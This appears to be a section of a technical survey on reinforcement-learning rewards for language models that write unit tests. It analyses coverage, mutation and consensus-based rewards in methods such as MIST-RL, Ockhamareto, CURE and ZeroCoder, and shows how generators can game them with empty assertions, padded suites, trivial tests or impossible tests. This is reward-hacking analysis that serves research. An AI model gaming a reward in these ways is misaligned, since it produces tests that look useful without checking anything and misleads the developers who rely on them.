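It is hard to tell whether generators specialise in the bugs they train on. Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter generator of input-output pairs exposed bugs in new LiveCodeBench programs about half as often as in familiar ones. But untrained Qwen3-32B fell even further, from 54.8% to 23.0%, so the new bugs were harder. The 3-billion-parameter pair generator dropped from 30.3% to 8.3%, while the same-sized generator that wrote harnesses dropped only from 31.4% to 17.7%. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that training on pairs risks overfitting to one kind of bug.

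### When the reference is wrong

All of these rewards depend on the reference solution. Suppose program A, which starts its maximum at 0, were the reference for the largest-number task. The software would discard T4, [-2, -1, -4] → -1, as invalid. It would accept a test that expects 0 for the same list. A correct program would fail that test and count as detected, so the generator would be rewarded for a false detection. To write such a test, the generator would have to make the same mistake as the reference, which is most likely when the mistake is common. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues replace wrong outputs with the reference's answers, so the generator wouldn't have to make the mistake itself.

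Faulty reference solutions are a practical concern. In preparing training data from TACO, Xu and colleagues had 7,918 problems with submitted solutions and enough tests. For about a fifth of these, no submitted solution passed all the tests, in some cases because their software couldn't check the problem's format. They removed those problems and kept 6,318. Lee and colleagues also trained on TACO but mention removing only tasks with no reference solution or with tests in an unsuitable format.

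Even a correct reference doesn't show whether the task allows an input. If the task forbids the empty list but the reference returns 0 for it, any program that crashes on that list counts as a caught bug, even if it does everything the task requires. A generator could learn to use forbidden inputs because they break so many programs.

Existing datasets have this problem too. *CodeHacker* (2026), which describes a system for finding tests that break competition programs, reports that only about 82% of TACO's own tests satisfy the constraints in the task descriptions. This affects TCS because it adds a program to its store of faulty programs when the program fails one of the dataset's tests. If that test uses a forbidden input, the program may be correct. If it is correct, no legitimate test can catch it, so the generator can earn the reward only by finding another forbidden input.

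## Are coverage and mutation scores harder to game than counts?

A detection reward needs a supply of faulty programs for every task, while coverage and mutation scores need only a correct program. Software can record which of that program's lines a test runs and can automatically make faulty copies of it. One early method rewarded tests for how they were written, without running any programs.

### Rewarding style

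Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, trained an early OpenAI coding model to write tests for C# methods. Their method, RLSQM, checked the text of each test for features of good style, such as containing an assertion (a statement that checks a result), calling the method under test, or not repeating an assertion. When the reward targeted a single feature, it was -1 for a test with a syntax error, 0 for a syntactically valid test without the feature, and 1 for one with it. A second model learned to predict these scores and supplied the reward during training.

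The best version raised the share of tests with an assertion from 73% to 96%, but this doesn't show that the tests caught more bugs. A test that wrongly expects the largest number in [1, 3, 2] to be 7 still has correct syntax, an assertion and a call to the right method. An empty test would earn the full reward for not repeating an assertion. Some models collapsed into writing empty tests, so Steenhoek and colleagues had to check the tests during training and keep a version that hadn't collapsed. They don't say which features led to the empty tests.

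### What coverage measures

In *PyTester*, Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues (2024) did run the tests. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to write tests from descriptions of programming problems. They compared seven mixtures of rewards for correct syntax, for passing on the reference solution, and for coverage, the share of the reference solution's lines that the tests run. The coverage reward applied only if all the tests passed. The table shows three of the seven results.

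| Reward | Suites with only valid tests (%) | Line coverage (%) | Mutation score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | 82.72 | 79.47 | 60.96 |
| Coverage only | 86.87 | 81.96 | 56.47 |
| Syntax and coverage | 84.41 | 80.98 | 61.45 |

Rewarding coverage alone produced the highest coverage of all seven reward mixtures, but the resulting tests caught fewer mutants than those from the model rewarded only for syntax. The coverage-only model seems to have gained its extra coverage by writing a larger share of valid test suites. Dividing each model's coverage by its share of valid suites gives about 94% for the coverage-only model and 96% for the syntax-only model. Almost any valid suite runs nearly all of these short programs, so the coverage reward worked much like an accuracy reward. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so part of the 4.5-point gap in mutation score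 could be due to chance.

The largest-number task shows why coverage is so easy to earn. Suppose that this is the reference solution:

```python
def largest(a):
    best = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The trivial test T1, [5] → 5, runs four of the five lines in the function's body. Any list whose largest number is greater than its first runs all five, even if the test doesn't check the answer, so the empty assertion that `largest([1, 3, 2])` is not None achieves full coverage. Huang and colleagues give coverage no weight in their reward because of such tests.

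Coverage makes more sense as a reward in *fuzzing*, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail. A crash counts as a finding there, so the tester doesn't need to predict an output. Masud and colleagues recommend using execution results as the main reward and adding coverage when a tester needs to explore, especially in fuzzing.

One could also reward each test only for the coverage it adds to the suite. According to Huang and colleagues, *TestDecision* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, building a suite one test at a time. This reward gives no credit for repetition, but a test can still add coverage without checking anything.

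### How mutation scores close the gap

A mutation score rises only when a test fails on a faulty copy of the program, called a mutant. The mutation rules that Zhu and colleagues published for their method, MIST-RL, produce five different mutants of the function above.

| Change | Effect | Valid tests that catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `x > best` becomes `x <= best` | Returns the smallest number | T2, T3, T4 |
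| `x > best` becomes `x != best` | Returns the last number, like program C | T2, T4 |
| `a[0]` becomes `a[1]` | Crashes on one-element lists | T1 |
| `x > best` becomes `x >= best` | None | None |
| `a[0]` becomes `a[-1]` | None | None |

Here is how several suites score on both measures, with the original three faulty programs for comparison.

| Suite | Lines covered | Mutants caught | Programs A, B and C caught |
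|---|---|---|---|
| Result for [1, 3, 2] is not None | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Easy: T1 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Padded: [1] → 1 to [10] → 10 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| T1 and T2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| T1 to T4 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

The mutation score removes the reward for the empty assertion and for padding the suite with one-element lists. But T1 and T2 together earn the highest possible score, so adding T3 and T4, the only valid tests that catch programs B and A, doesn't raise it.

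A test can catch a mutant that crashes even if its assertion checks nothing. In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) took tests from open-source Java projects, kept each test's setup code, and replaced the final check with one that always succeeds. These tests still caught about 40% as many mutants as the versions with human-written checks, because the setup code alone made many mutants fail. A generator could therefore earn a mutation reward for tests that check nothing, unless the reward subtracts the mutants that an empty check would catch.

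Li and colleagues also found that asking a model to repair failing tests weakened its checks, even without any training. In their example, the model first expected a count of exactly 1, then a count above 0, and finally checked only that an object existed. With one model, repair raised the share of tests that passed from 55.0% to 68.4%. But on tests that passed under every method in the comparison, the repaired checks caught 87.5% as many mutants as the human-written ones, down from 92.8% without repair. Feedback about whether tests passed favoured easier checks, much as an accuracy reward does.

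### Paying only for new mutants

Zhu and colleagues designed MIST-RL (March 2026) to prevent the redundancy they had found in CodeRM-8B's tests, so it rewards a test only for mutants that earlier tests in the suite missed. The generator reads the function's code and writes its tests in sequence. The reward for test number t is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{\text{fail}} & \text{if the test is invalid} \\ -\rho_t & \text{if it is valid but catches no new mutant} \\ \alpha Q_t + \beta \Delta_t & \text{if it is valid and catches a new mutant} \end{cases}$$

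Δ_t is the number of new mutants, weighted by difficulty. Q_t is the capped bonus for specific assertions mentioned earlier. The penalty for a redundant test grows with its position in the suite. With Zhu and colleagues' settings, it is

$$\rho_t = 0.5\,e^{t/10}$$

or about 0.55 for the first test, 0.82 for the fifth and 1.36 for the tenth. Padding therefore lowers the reward, and the longer the suite, the more each useless test costs. For the largest-number function, however, a generator that has written T1 and T2 would also be penalised for adding T3 or T4.

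The reward for the whole suite is the sum divided by the square root of the number of tests, K:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{t=1}^{K} r_t$$

This can discourage even a test that catches new mutants. Suppose that four tests have each caught 10 new mutants of equal weight. Ignoring the small bonus for assertions, a fifth test must catch at least 5 more to raise the total reward. Huang and colleagues criticise MIST-RL for letting a suite grow as long as each test adds something, but under this formula the addition has to be fairly large. (The pseudocode in the appendix leaves out the division.)

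The paper also gives two sets of values for the main reward, which encourage different behaviour. The first has β = 3 and a penalty of 1 for an invalid test, while the second has β = 1 and a penalty of 10. If we ignore the smaller terms, a test that would catch one new mutant is worth attempting under the first set if its chance of being valid exceeds 25%, but under the second only if that chance exceeds 91%. The second set would therefore discourage most tests whose outputs are hard to predict.

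Another passage describes saving computing time by scoring tests only on mutants that a simple smoke test (a basic check that a program works) can catch. Taken literally, this would remove the hard mutants from the reward. The description may be wrong, since the trained generator did learn to catch some subtle mutants. For example, one mutant of a function that checks whether rotating a list can sort it skips the rotation by one place. The generator caught this mutant with [2, 1], while the tests from the starting model, CodeRM-8B, used longer lists and missed it.

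Zhu and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B with this reward and evaluated it on two sets of short Python problems.

| Generator | HumanEval+: mutants caught (%) | HumanEval+: tests per suite | MBPP+: mutants caught (%) | MBPP+: tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.53 | 7.61 | 61.08 | 6.55 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 58.69 | 5.12 | 66.50 | 4.35 |
| MIST-RL | 74.03 | 6.14 | 70.27 | 5.17 |

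On HumanEval+, training raised the share of mutants caught by 28.5 points but the validity rate by only about 4, from 70.61% to 74.86%. Most of the increase in mutants caught must therefore have come from tests that were better at exposing faults.

When Zhu and colleagues rewarded all caught mutants instead of only new ones, the mutation score on HumanEval+ fell to 65.1%, and they report that the generator settled on simple, repetitive tests. Without the growing penalty, the score stayed high but the average suite size rose from 6.14 to 14.20 tests, so a mutation reward alone didn't prevent padding.

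### Rewarding small suites

*Ockhamareto*, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, trains a generator to write a whole suite in one answer. If C is the share of tests that are valid and M is the mutation score, the quality of a suite is

$$q = 0.2C + 0.8M$$

A suite that doesn't run gets 0. The training system samples eight suites per function and gives some of them a bonus for being small. To decide which ones, it uses *Pareto dominance*, a way of comparing options on two measures without deciding how much one is worth in terms of the other. Suite j dominates suite i if it is at least as good, has no more tests, and is strictly better on one of the two. With n as the number of tests, the conditions are

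$$q_j \geq q_i, \quad n_j \leq n_i, \quad \text{and} \quad q_j > q_i \ \text{or}\ n_j < n_i$$

Suites that no other suite dominates receive

$$b_i = 0.15 + 0.15 \cdot \text{rank}_i$$

where the rank lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for smaller suites.

Unlike standard GRPO, the method also gives separate credit to each test. In Huang and colleagues' example, a suite of three valid tests runs against 100 mutants. The first test catches 40 mutants, the second catches 2 that the first missed, and the third catches nothing new.

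1. The tests score 0.40, 0.02 and 0.
2. Subtracting the average of 0.14 gives 0.26, -0.12 and -0.14.
3. Multiplying by a weight of 0.5 gives 0.13, -0.06 and -0.07.

The training system adds these numbers to the advantage of the text in each test, so it reinforces the first test more than the others.

The second test caught two mutants that the first had missed, but Huang and colleagues call both it and the third test redundant. Its credit is almost as negative as that of the useless third test. This could teach a generator to favour tests that catch many common bugs and neglect rare ones. Credit also depends on order, because only the first test to catch a mutant gets credit for it. Huang and colleagues intend this, since they want the most useful tests to come first.

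The main evaluation used 2,126 Python functions and a 4-billion-parameter generator. Huang and colleagues counted only the first five tests in each suite. "Plain GRPO" used only the quality score. The MIST-RL result comes from their reimplementation.

| Generator | Mutation score (%) | Valid tests (%) | Average tests counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Plain GRPO | 18.9 | 42.0 | 3.43 |
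| MIST-RL | 31.3 | 72.7 | 4.67 |
| *Ockhamareto* without credit per test | 41.2 | 77.1 | 3.07 |
| *Ockhamareto* without the size bonus | 40.0 | 67.2 | 3.21 |
| *Ockhamareto* | 49.9 | 68.8 | 2.60 |

*Ockhamareto* caught far more mutants than MIST-RL, even though fewer of its tests were valid. Its first test alone caught 33.3% of the mutants, more than MIST-RL's first five tests combined. But the comparison counted only the first five tests from each generator, which favors one trained to put its best tests first. The other generators wrote 12 to 16 tests on average, so the limit discarded most of their tests. The original MIST-RL wrote only about six tests per suite, so the reimplementation used in the comparison may not have controlled length as well.

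Rewarding a generator mainly for catching mutants may not stop it from drifting towards easier tests. With plain GRPO, the reward gave catching mutants four times the weight of validity, but validity improved much more than mutant detection. On a benchmark of larger open-source projects, the share of valid tests rose from 46.7% to 76.7% while the mutation score fell from 16.6% to 13.6%.

### Can a tiny suite earn the bonus?

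Huang and colleagues write that any suite that gives up quality to become smaller is dominated by its "larger-but-better neighbor" and earns no bonus. Their formula contradicts this, because a suite can dominate another only if it has no more tests than the other, so a larger suite can never dominate a smaller one. Elsewhere they agree with the formula, saying that neither suite dominates if one has one more test and catches one more mutant than the other.

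The best of the shortest suites in a group therefore always earns the bonus, however few mutants it catches. It also has the highest rank, so it receives the maximum bonus of 0.30. Even a suite consisting of a single invalid test would earn the maximum if every other suite in the group were longer.

Suppose a group for the largest-number function contains the easy suite, the suite with T1 and T2, and the suite with T1 to T4. If rank runs from 0 for the largest eligible suite to 1 for the smallest, the rewards are as follows.

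| Suite | Quality | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| T1 and T2 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| T1 to T4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |

The easy suite earns the largest bonus but still comes last. The suite that catches programs A, B and C earns no bonus, because the suite with T1 and T2 catches the same mutants with fewer tests. Training would reinforce only the suite with T1 and T2, which misses A and B.

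The smallest eligible suite gets a bonus 0.15 higher than the largest. If all their tests are valid, this is worth as much as 0.15/0.8, or about 19 points of mutation score. A one-test suite therefore beats a larger one whose mutation score is up to 19 points higher. The rank term brings back a trade-off between tests and mutants, although Huang and colleagues say that Pareto dominance avoids setting a fixed exchange rate between them.

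After training, *Ockhamareto* wrote 3.02 tests per function on average, with a maximum of 6, so training did not reduce its suites to a single test. Doubling both parts of the bonus reduced the average number of tests counted from 2.60 to 2.31 and the mutation score from 49.9% to 47.2%. These changes are small, but they are in the direction one would expect from an incentive to write fewer tests. The reward gives quality enough weight that a one-test suite is a poor choice when a second or third test catches many more mutants.

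When the weight on credit per test rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the average suite shrank further, from 2.60 tests to 2.18, but this may be only because more suites were broken. The share of working suites fell from 85% to 73%, and broken suites probably count as having no tests. Dividing each average by the share of working suites gives about three tests per working suite at both settings. Counting broken suites as empty probably also explains why the untrained model averages only 2.53 tests in the table, although it wrote far more.

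Removing the bonus lowered the mutation score by 9.9 points, and removing the credit per test lowered it by 8.7. Each component alone still did much better than plain GRPO, so their benefits partly overlap. Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. When comparing credit weights, they also chose the version of each model with the highest mutation score, which may make those results look better than they would on new functions.

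Another concern is that the generator writes about three tests regardless of how many the function needs. At least 90% of its suites have three tests or fewer. Huang and colleagues sampled many suites for 100 functions to find the point after which further tests add little. The median was three tests, but functions ranged from 1 to 14, and neither the length nor the complexity of the code predicted the number. The bonus seems to have trained the generator to write a good number of tests on average, but not to write more for the functions that need them.

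A system can also remove redundant tests after generating them. *Testuary* (2026) describes a system that merges several independently generated suites, selects a smaller set of tests that preserves their combined results, and then targets the remaining gaps in coverage and mutation score. The system reached a mutation score of 98.6%, compared with 68.2% for CoverUp, an existing system, and its final suites were smaller on average. This approach needs no reward for small suites during training, but it uses many more model calls and needs the program's code when it generates the tests.

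### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no valid test can catch them. In the largest-number function, replacing `>` with `>=` makes the function also update the maximum when it reaches an equal number, which doesn't change the result. MIST-RL's filter checks that a changed constant differs from the original, but this doesn't exclude either of the two harmless mutants in the example.

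Such mutants affect every suite in a GRPO group equally, so they don't change which suite catches the most. But they can reduce the weight of the mutation term in a combined reward. If two of five mutants are harmless, the mutation term in *Ockhamareto* can reach at most 0.48 instead of 0.8, so validity and the size bonus matter relatively more.

Mutants that differ from the original program only in unimportant ways may do more harm. MIST-RL also changes text inside programs, which could include the wording of an error message. A test that requires the exact original wording would catch such a mutant and earn a reward, but it would also reject a correct program whose message is worded differently.

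*Ockhamareto* uses a fixed set of mutants for each function, which makes scoring much faster. The generator is unlikely to have memorised which tests catch them, because most functions appeared at most once in training, which covered 240 updates with 32 functions each (7,680 in total) from a set of about 10,500. It could more easily learn which kinds of change the mutation software makes. Four of the five evaluation benchmarks used the same software, so they wouldn't reveal this specialisation.

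The fifth benchmark used wrong programs people submitted to coding competitions. *Ockhamareto* caught 44.6% of them, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL and 11.6% for the untrained model, so training on small inserted faults helped with real mistakes. However, plain GRPO caught only 10.0%, less than the untrained model, although it had improved on mutants in the main evaluation. Liang and colleagues avoid relying on this transfer by training on a fixed collection of wrong solutions, but such collections exist for far fewer programs.

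MIST-RL's gain in program selection was much smaller than its gain on mutants. Zhu and colleagues used its tests to choose among ten programs for each HumanEval+ problem. The chosen program was correct for 48.78% of the problems, compared with 45.73% when they used tests from CodeRM-8B, a difference of five problems out of 164. With 20 programs per problem, the difference was only two problems.

The way they generated these tests may have limited the gain. Their system wrote a separate suite for each candidate program, with that program's code in the generator's prompt. The code was correct during training, but many of the candidates were wrong, so a generator that works out expected outputs from the code could copy a candidate's mistake into its tests.

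## What can be rewarded when no correct program is available?

Mutation scores start from a correct program, and the detection rewards described earlier use one to check expected outputs. Many programming tasks come without one, so a training system has to infer whether a test is valid from other evidence, such as trusted tests for the same task, the behaviour of programs that may be wrong, or the judgement of another model.

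### Why agreement is not enough

A simple substitute is to sample several programs and reward a test for the share of them that pass it. Suppose the sample contains the reference solution and programs A, B and C for the largest-number task, but the training system has no record of which is which. The trivial test T1 scores 1.0, T2 and T3 score 0.75, T4 scores 0.5, and the invalid test T5 scores 0.25. The reward correctly ranks the invalid test last, but it ranks the valid tests in the wrong order, because a valid test scores lower the more faulty programs it catches.

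The system can also run all the programs on an input and treat the most common output as correct. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) uses this kind of vote, which needs no generated expected outputs, and reports gains both in choosing programs and in training. For T4's input, [-2, -1, -4], the vote gives the right answer, -1, because the reference and B both return it, while A returns 0 and C returns -4. But if three of the sampled programs started their maximum at 0, as A does, 0 would be the most common output and T4 would count as invalid.

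Training on such votes can make the mistake more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer wins the vote, training reinforces it, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Wrong majorities were much more common on harder questions. Inputs that expose bugs also tend to be hard, so votes may be least reliable on the most useful tests. Some models still improve by training on their own votes, but according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is not yet settled when this works.

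Agreement between programs is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote small tasks and programs to solve them, and the programs' outputs became the answer key for further training. In the first round of one run, the key matched the misreading on all 431 tasks they could check. After three rounds, the model gave the true answer at most 3% of the time on questions where the misreading mattered. That share rose to between 23% and 58% when a copy of the model without the planted error wrote the programs for the key. The study trained a model to predict outputs rather than write tests, but an answer key serves the same purpose as a test's expected output.

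### Trusted tests instead of a reference solution

CURE, a method by Wang and colleagues, trains one model to write both programs and tests. It labels a sampled program correct if the program passes all the trusted tests for the task, and wrong otherwise. CURE needs trusted tests only during training, so the generator can later write tests for tasks that have none.

Wang and colleagues derive the reward from best-of-N selection. They consider one correct program, one wrong program and a generated test, and define three probabilities:

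- p_u is the probability that the test is valid.
- p₀₁ is the probability that the wrong program passes a valid test.
- p₀₀ is the probability that the wrong program passes an invalid test.

The correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one. A test therefore puts it one point ahead if the test is valid and the wrong program fails, which has probability p_u(1 - p₀₁). The wrong program moves ahead if the test is invalid and the program happens to return the same wrong output, which has probability (1 - p_u)p₀₀. In all other cases the two programs tie. The correct program's average lead per test is

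$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

A generator that writes only valid but trivial tests has p_u = 1 and p₀₁ = 1, so μ = 0. A generator half of whose tests are invalid can have a higher μ. If wrong programs pass half of its valid tests and a tenth of its invalid ones, μ = 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.2.

Wang and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests m grows, the probability that the correct program outscores the wrong one approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive. In that case

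$$\Pr[\text{the correct program scores higher}] \ge 1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$$

The guarantee is loose. With 16 perfect tests (μ = 1) it gives only 86%, although a single perfect test would always favour the correct program. The inequality used in the proof would allow a 2 in place of the 8, as in Xu and colleagues' bound.

The proof assumes that the tests are independent and every test has the same three probabilities. It also uses one value of p₀₁ for all wrong programs, which hides differences between bugs. Suppose a generator writes T2 half the time and T4 the other half. Its tests catch programs A, B and C half the time on average, so μ = 0.5. But neither test catches B, so writing more of them will never distinguish B from a correct program.

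### The reward for a single test

CURE estimates μ for each test from the programs in the sample. Let W be the number of programs labelled wrong, and w the number of those that pass the test. Let a be 1 if every program labelled correct passes the test, and 0 otherwise. Using a as the estimate of p_u, and w/W as the estimate of both p₀₁ and p₀₀, gives

$$\hat\mu = a\left(1-\frac{w}{W}\right) - (1-a)\frac{w}{W} = a - \frac{w}{W}$$

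W is the same for every test of a task, so multiplying by it doesn't affect the ranking. The reward is

$$R = aW - w$$

If all the correct programs pass, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails. If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes.

The paper's printed formula for *a* multiplies over all the sampled programs, including the wrong ones, so a single wrong program makes the product 0 and removes the reward for validity. The derivation in Appendix A contains the same product. This section uses the version described in the accompanying text, which multiplies over the correct programs only.

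Here are the rewards on the largest-number task when the trusted tests label the reference correct and A, B and C wrong. The last column shows the rewards when the sample doesn't include the reference.

| Test | Programs that pass | Reward with the reference | Reward with only A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: [5] → 5 | All | 0 | 0 |
| T2: [1, 3, 2] → 3 | Reference, A, B | 1 | 1 |
| T3: [1, 2, 3] → 3 | Reference, A, C | 1 | 1 |
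| T4: [-2, -1, -4] → -1 | Reference, B | 2 | 2 |
| T5: [-3, -7] → -7 | C | -1 | 2 |
| [5] → 6 | None | 0 | 3 |

When the sample includes the reference, trivial tests earn nothing and hard inputs are worth the risk of a wrong output. If the generator gets T4's output right 80% of the time, and its wrong outputs match no program's answer, T4 earns 1.6 on average. T2 earns 0.95 on average if its output is right 95% of the time.

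The wrong test [5] → 6 scores the same as the trivial test T1. This makes sense for selecting programs, because a test that every program fails leaves the ranking unchanged, as does one that every program passes. In debugging, however, such a wrong test could lead a model to break correct code, and the reward discourages it no more than a trivial test.

When no sampled program is correct, the reward encourages invalid tests. There are no correct programs to fail a test, so a is 1 for every test and the reward counts the programs that fail it. The impossible test [5] → 6 then gets the highest reward. Reading the printed formula literally doesn't help, because it lowers every reward by W and leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail about 44% of the time. Neither the published algorithm nor the derivation makes an exception for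 tasks where no sampled program is correct.

When its trusted tests are weak, CURE can also penalise a generator for finding bugs that those tests miss. If T1 and T2 were the only trusted tests, programs A and B would count as correct. T3 would then earn -1, the same as the invalid test T5, because it catches a bug in B that T1 and T2 missed.

### What CURE achieved

Wang and colleagues trained on 4,500 of the easier tasks from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, sampling 16 programs and 16 tests per task. They trained two standard models for 350 steps and a model that reasons at length, Qwen3-4B, for 50. The table averages their results over five benchmarks. "Selected" means that the program was chosen from the model's 16 programs using its own 16 tests.

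| Model | Valid tests (%) | One attempt (%) | Selected (%) | Gain from selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3 | 30.2 | 36.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with CURE | 60.0 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with CURE | 82.9 | 42.1 | 53.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B with CURE | 78.5 | 64.9 | 70.8 | 5.9 |

Validity rose sharply in all three models, so any reward for impossible tests on unsolved tasks didn't dominate training. But the gain from selection grew much less than validity did, except in the smallest standard model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of valid tests doubled while the gain from selection rose by only 2.3 points. Many of the new valid tests may have been easy, or the earlier invalid tests may have done little harm because wrong programs seldom passed them.

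Qwen3-4B's reward could also favour easy tests. To shorten the model's reasoning, Wang and colleagues replaced the reward with a score based on response length. Among tests with above-average rewards, only length mattered, and those with responses longer than the median received a negative score. An input whose output takes many steps to work out could therefore lose reward, even if it caught more bugs. The model's responses shrank to about 65% of their original length.

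The trained Qwen3-4B still wrote useful tests for other models' programs. When its tests replaced GPT-4o-mini's own for selecting among GPT-4o-mini's programs, the selected program was correct on 53.8% of tasks, up from 48.3%.

Wang and colleagues also compared CURE's reward with a simpler one, which is 1 if every correct program passes the test and 0 otherwise. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with each reward. With the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of invalid ones. With CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. If 80% of the tests were valid in both cases, μ would be about 0.43 with the simple reward and 0.49 with CURE's.

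This supports the prediction that rewarding validity alone produces more permissive tests. The evidence is limited because the two versions also wrote different programs, and one may have produced wrong programs that were easier to catch. Wang and colleagues don't give the untrained model's figures, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simple reward made tests more permissive than they were before training.

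### Rewarding information

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, changed the reward so that an impossible test earns nothing even when no program is correct. Their method, CoVer, also needs trusted tests but no reference solution. Instead of labelling each program correct or wrong, it gives program i a score y_i, the share of trusted tests it passes. If E_i is 1 when program i passes the generated test and 0 when it fails, the test's reward is

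$$R = \begin{cases} I(E;y) & \text{if } \text{Cov}(E,y) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

I(E; y) is the *mutual information*, which measures how much a program's result on the generated test reveals about its score on the trusted tests. The covariance condition requires that better programs be more likely to pass. A test that gives every program the same result has no mutual information and earns 0.

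If T1 to T4 are the trusted tests, the reference scores 1, A and B score 0.75, and C scores 0.5. These are the resulting rewards, in bits.

| Test | With the reference | With only A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (trivial) | 0 | 0 |
| T2 (catches C) | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| T3 (catches B) | 0 | 0 |
| T4 (catches A and C) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| T5 (invalid, only C passes) | 0 | 0 |
| [5] → 6 (invalid, none pass) | 0 | 0 |
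| [-3, -7] → 0 (invalid, only A passes) | 0 | 0.25 |

CoVer closes CURE's loophole for impossible tests, but it favours tests that rank programs roughly as the trusted tests do. T3 gets no reward because B isn't a below-average program. A test for a subtle bug could go unrewarded for the same reason, since subtle bugs often occur in otherwise good programs. An invalid test can still get a reward if an above-average program makes the same mistake, as the last row shows.

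CoVer samples 32 tests per task and keeps 16, prioritizing tests with different inputs and different patterns of passes and failures. This method identifies [1] → 1 and [2] → 2 as redundant. But two tests for different bugs also look redundant if no sampled program has either bug.

Nunez and Najafirad trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards and measured how often its programs were correct on the first attempt, averaged over five benchmarks.

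| Training | Correct programs (%) |
|---|---|
| Programs only | 33.51 |
| Programs and tests, with a reward if all correct programs pass | 33.91 |
| Programs and tests, with information gain from all-or-nothing scores | 34.75 |
| Programs and tests, with CoVer's full reward | 35.94 |

Training the model to write tests under the simple validity reward added only 0.4 points, less than the 0.61-point difference between two runs of the full method. CoVer's full reward added 2.4 points. These figures measure the model's programs, so they are indirect evidence about its tests. Keeping all 32 tests, including redundant ones, lowered the result to 34.27%.

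### Training on consensus alone

In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models without trusted tests or reference solutions. For each task, one model writes eight programs and eight tests, and the system runs every program on every test. A selection rule then picks a group of programs that the results suggest are correct. For example, the CodeT rule groups programs that pass the same tests and chooses the group with the strongest agreement. Programs in the chosen group receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0.

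To score a test, the system picks one program from the chosen group and makes mutants of it. Ignoring a penalty for tests that don't run, the reward is

$$R = \text{agreement} + \lambda \cdot \text{mutation}$$

Agreement is 1 if the chosen program passes the test, and mutation is the share of that program's mutants that fail it. The weight λ on mutation rises from 1 to 1.5 during training. Fan and colleagues added the mutation term because agreement alone would reward an assertion that is always true. Such a test still earns 1, but a test that mutants fail can earn up to 2.5.

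Taken literally, the formula would reward impossible tests. Such a test has no agreement, but every mutant fails it, so it would earn λ. By the end of training, that would be more than the reward for any valid test that caught less than a third of the mutants. The software probably prevents this. One trained generator's tests were 31.6% invalid but had a mutation score of only 20.1%, which would be almost impossible if failures on invalid tests counted. The reward presumably uses the same check as the evaluation.

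Before training, Fan and colleagues also removed tasks on which the programs and tests produced too few distinct patterns of results, leaving roughly 1,000 to 1,400 of 5,000 tasks for each model. They then measured the tests with reference solutions that they hadn't used in training. The table shows results on LiveCodeBench with the CodeT rule. The mutation score is the average for a single test, so it is lower than a score for a whole suite.

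| Model | Valid tests before (%) | Valid tests after (%) | Mutation score before (%) | Mutation score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.5 | 67.2 | 3.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 | 99.7 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.4 | 91.3 | 6.2 | 15.2 |

Consensus training made two models' tests more accurate and better at revealing bugs. It didn't help Qwen3-4B, whose tests were almost all valid from the start but caught few mutants. Because their accuracy had almost no room to improve, the mutation term should have been the main influence on these tests, yet they caught no more mutants after training.

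In a version that also used ten labelled tasks, removing the mutation term hurt all three models. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score for writing programs fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, close to the untrained model's 34.7%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests had become trivial. The combined score for tests fell only from 54.1 to 51.9, but it averages validity with mutation scores, so a rise in one can hide a fall in the other.

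The mutation term can't correct a wrong consensus. If most of the programs share program A's mistake, a test that expects 0 for [-3, -7] agrees with the chosen program and may catch many of its mutants. The reward then favours tests that check precisely for the wrong behaviour. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) likewise warns that generated tests can inherit the generator's blind spots.

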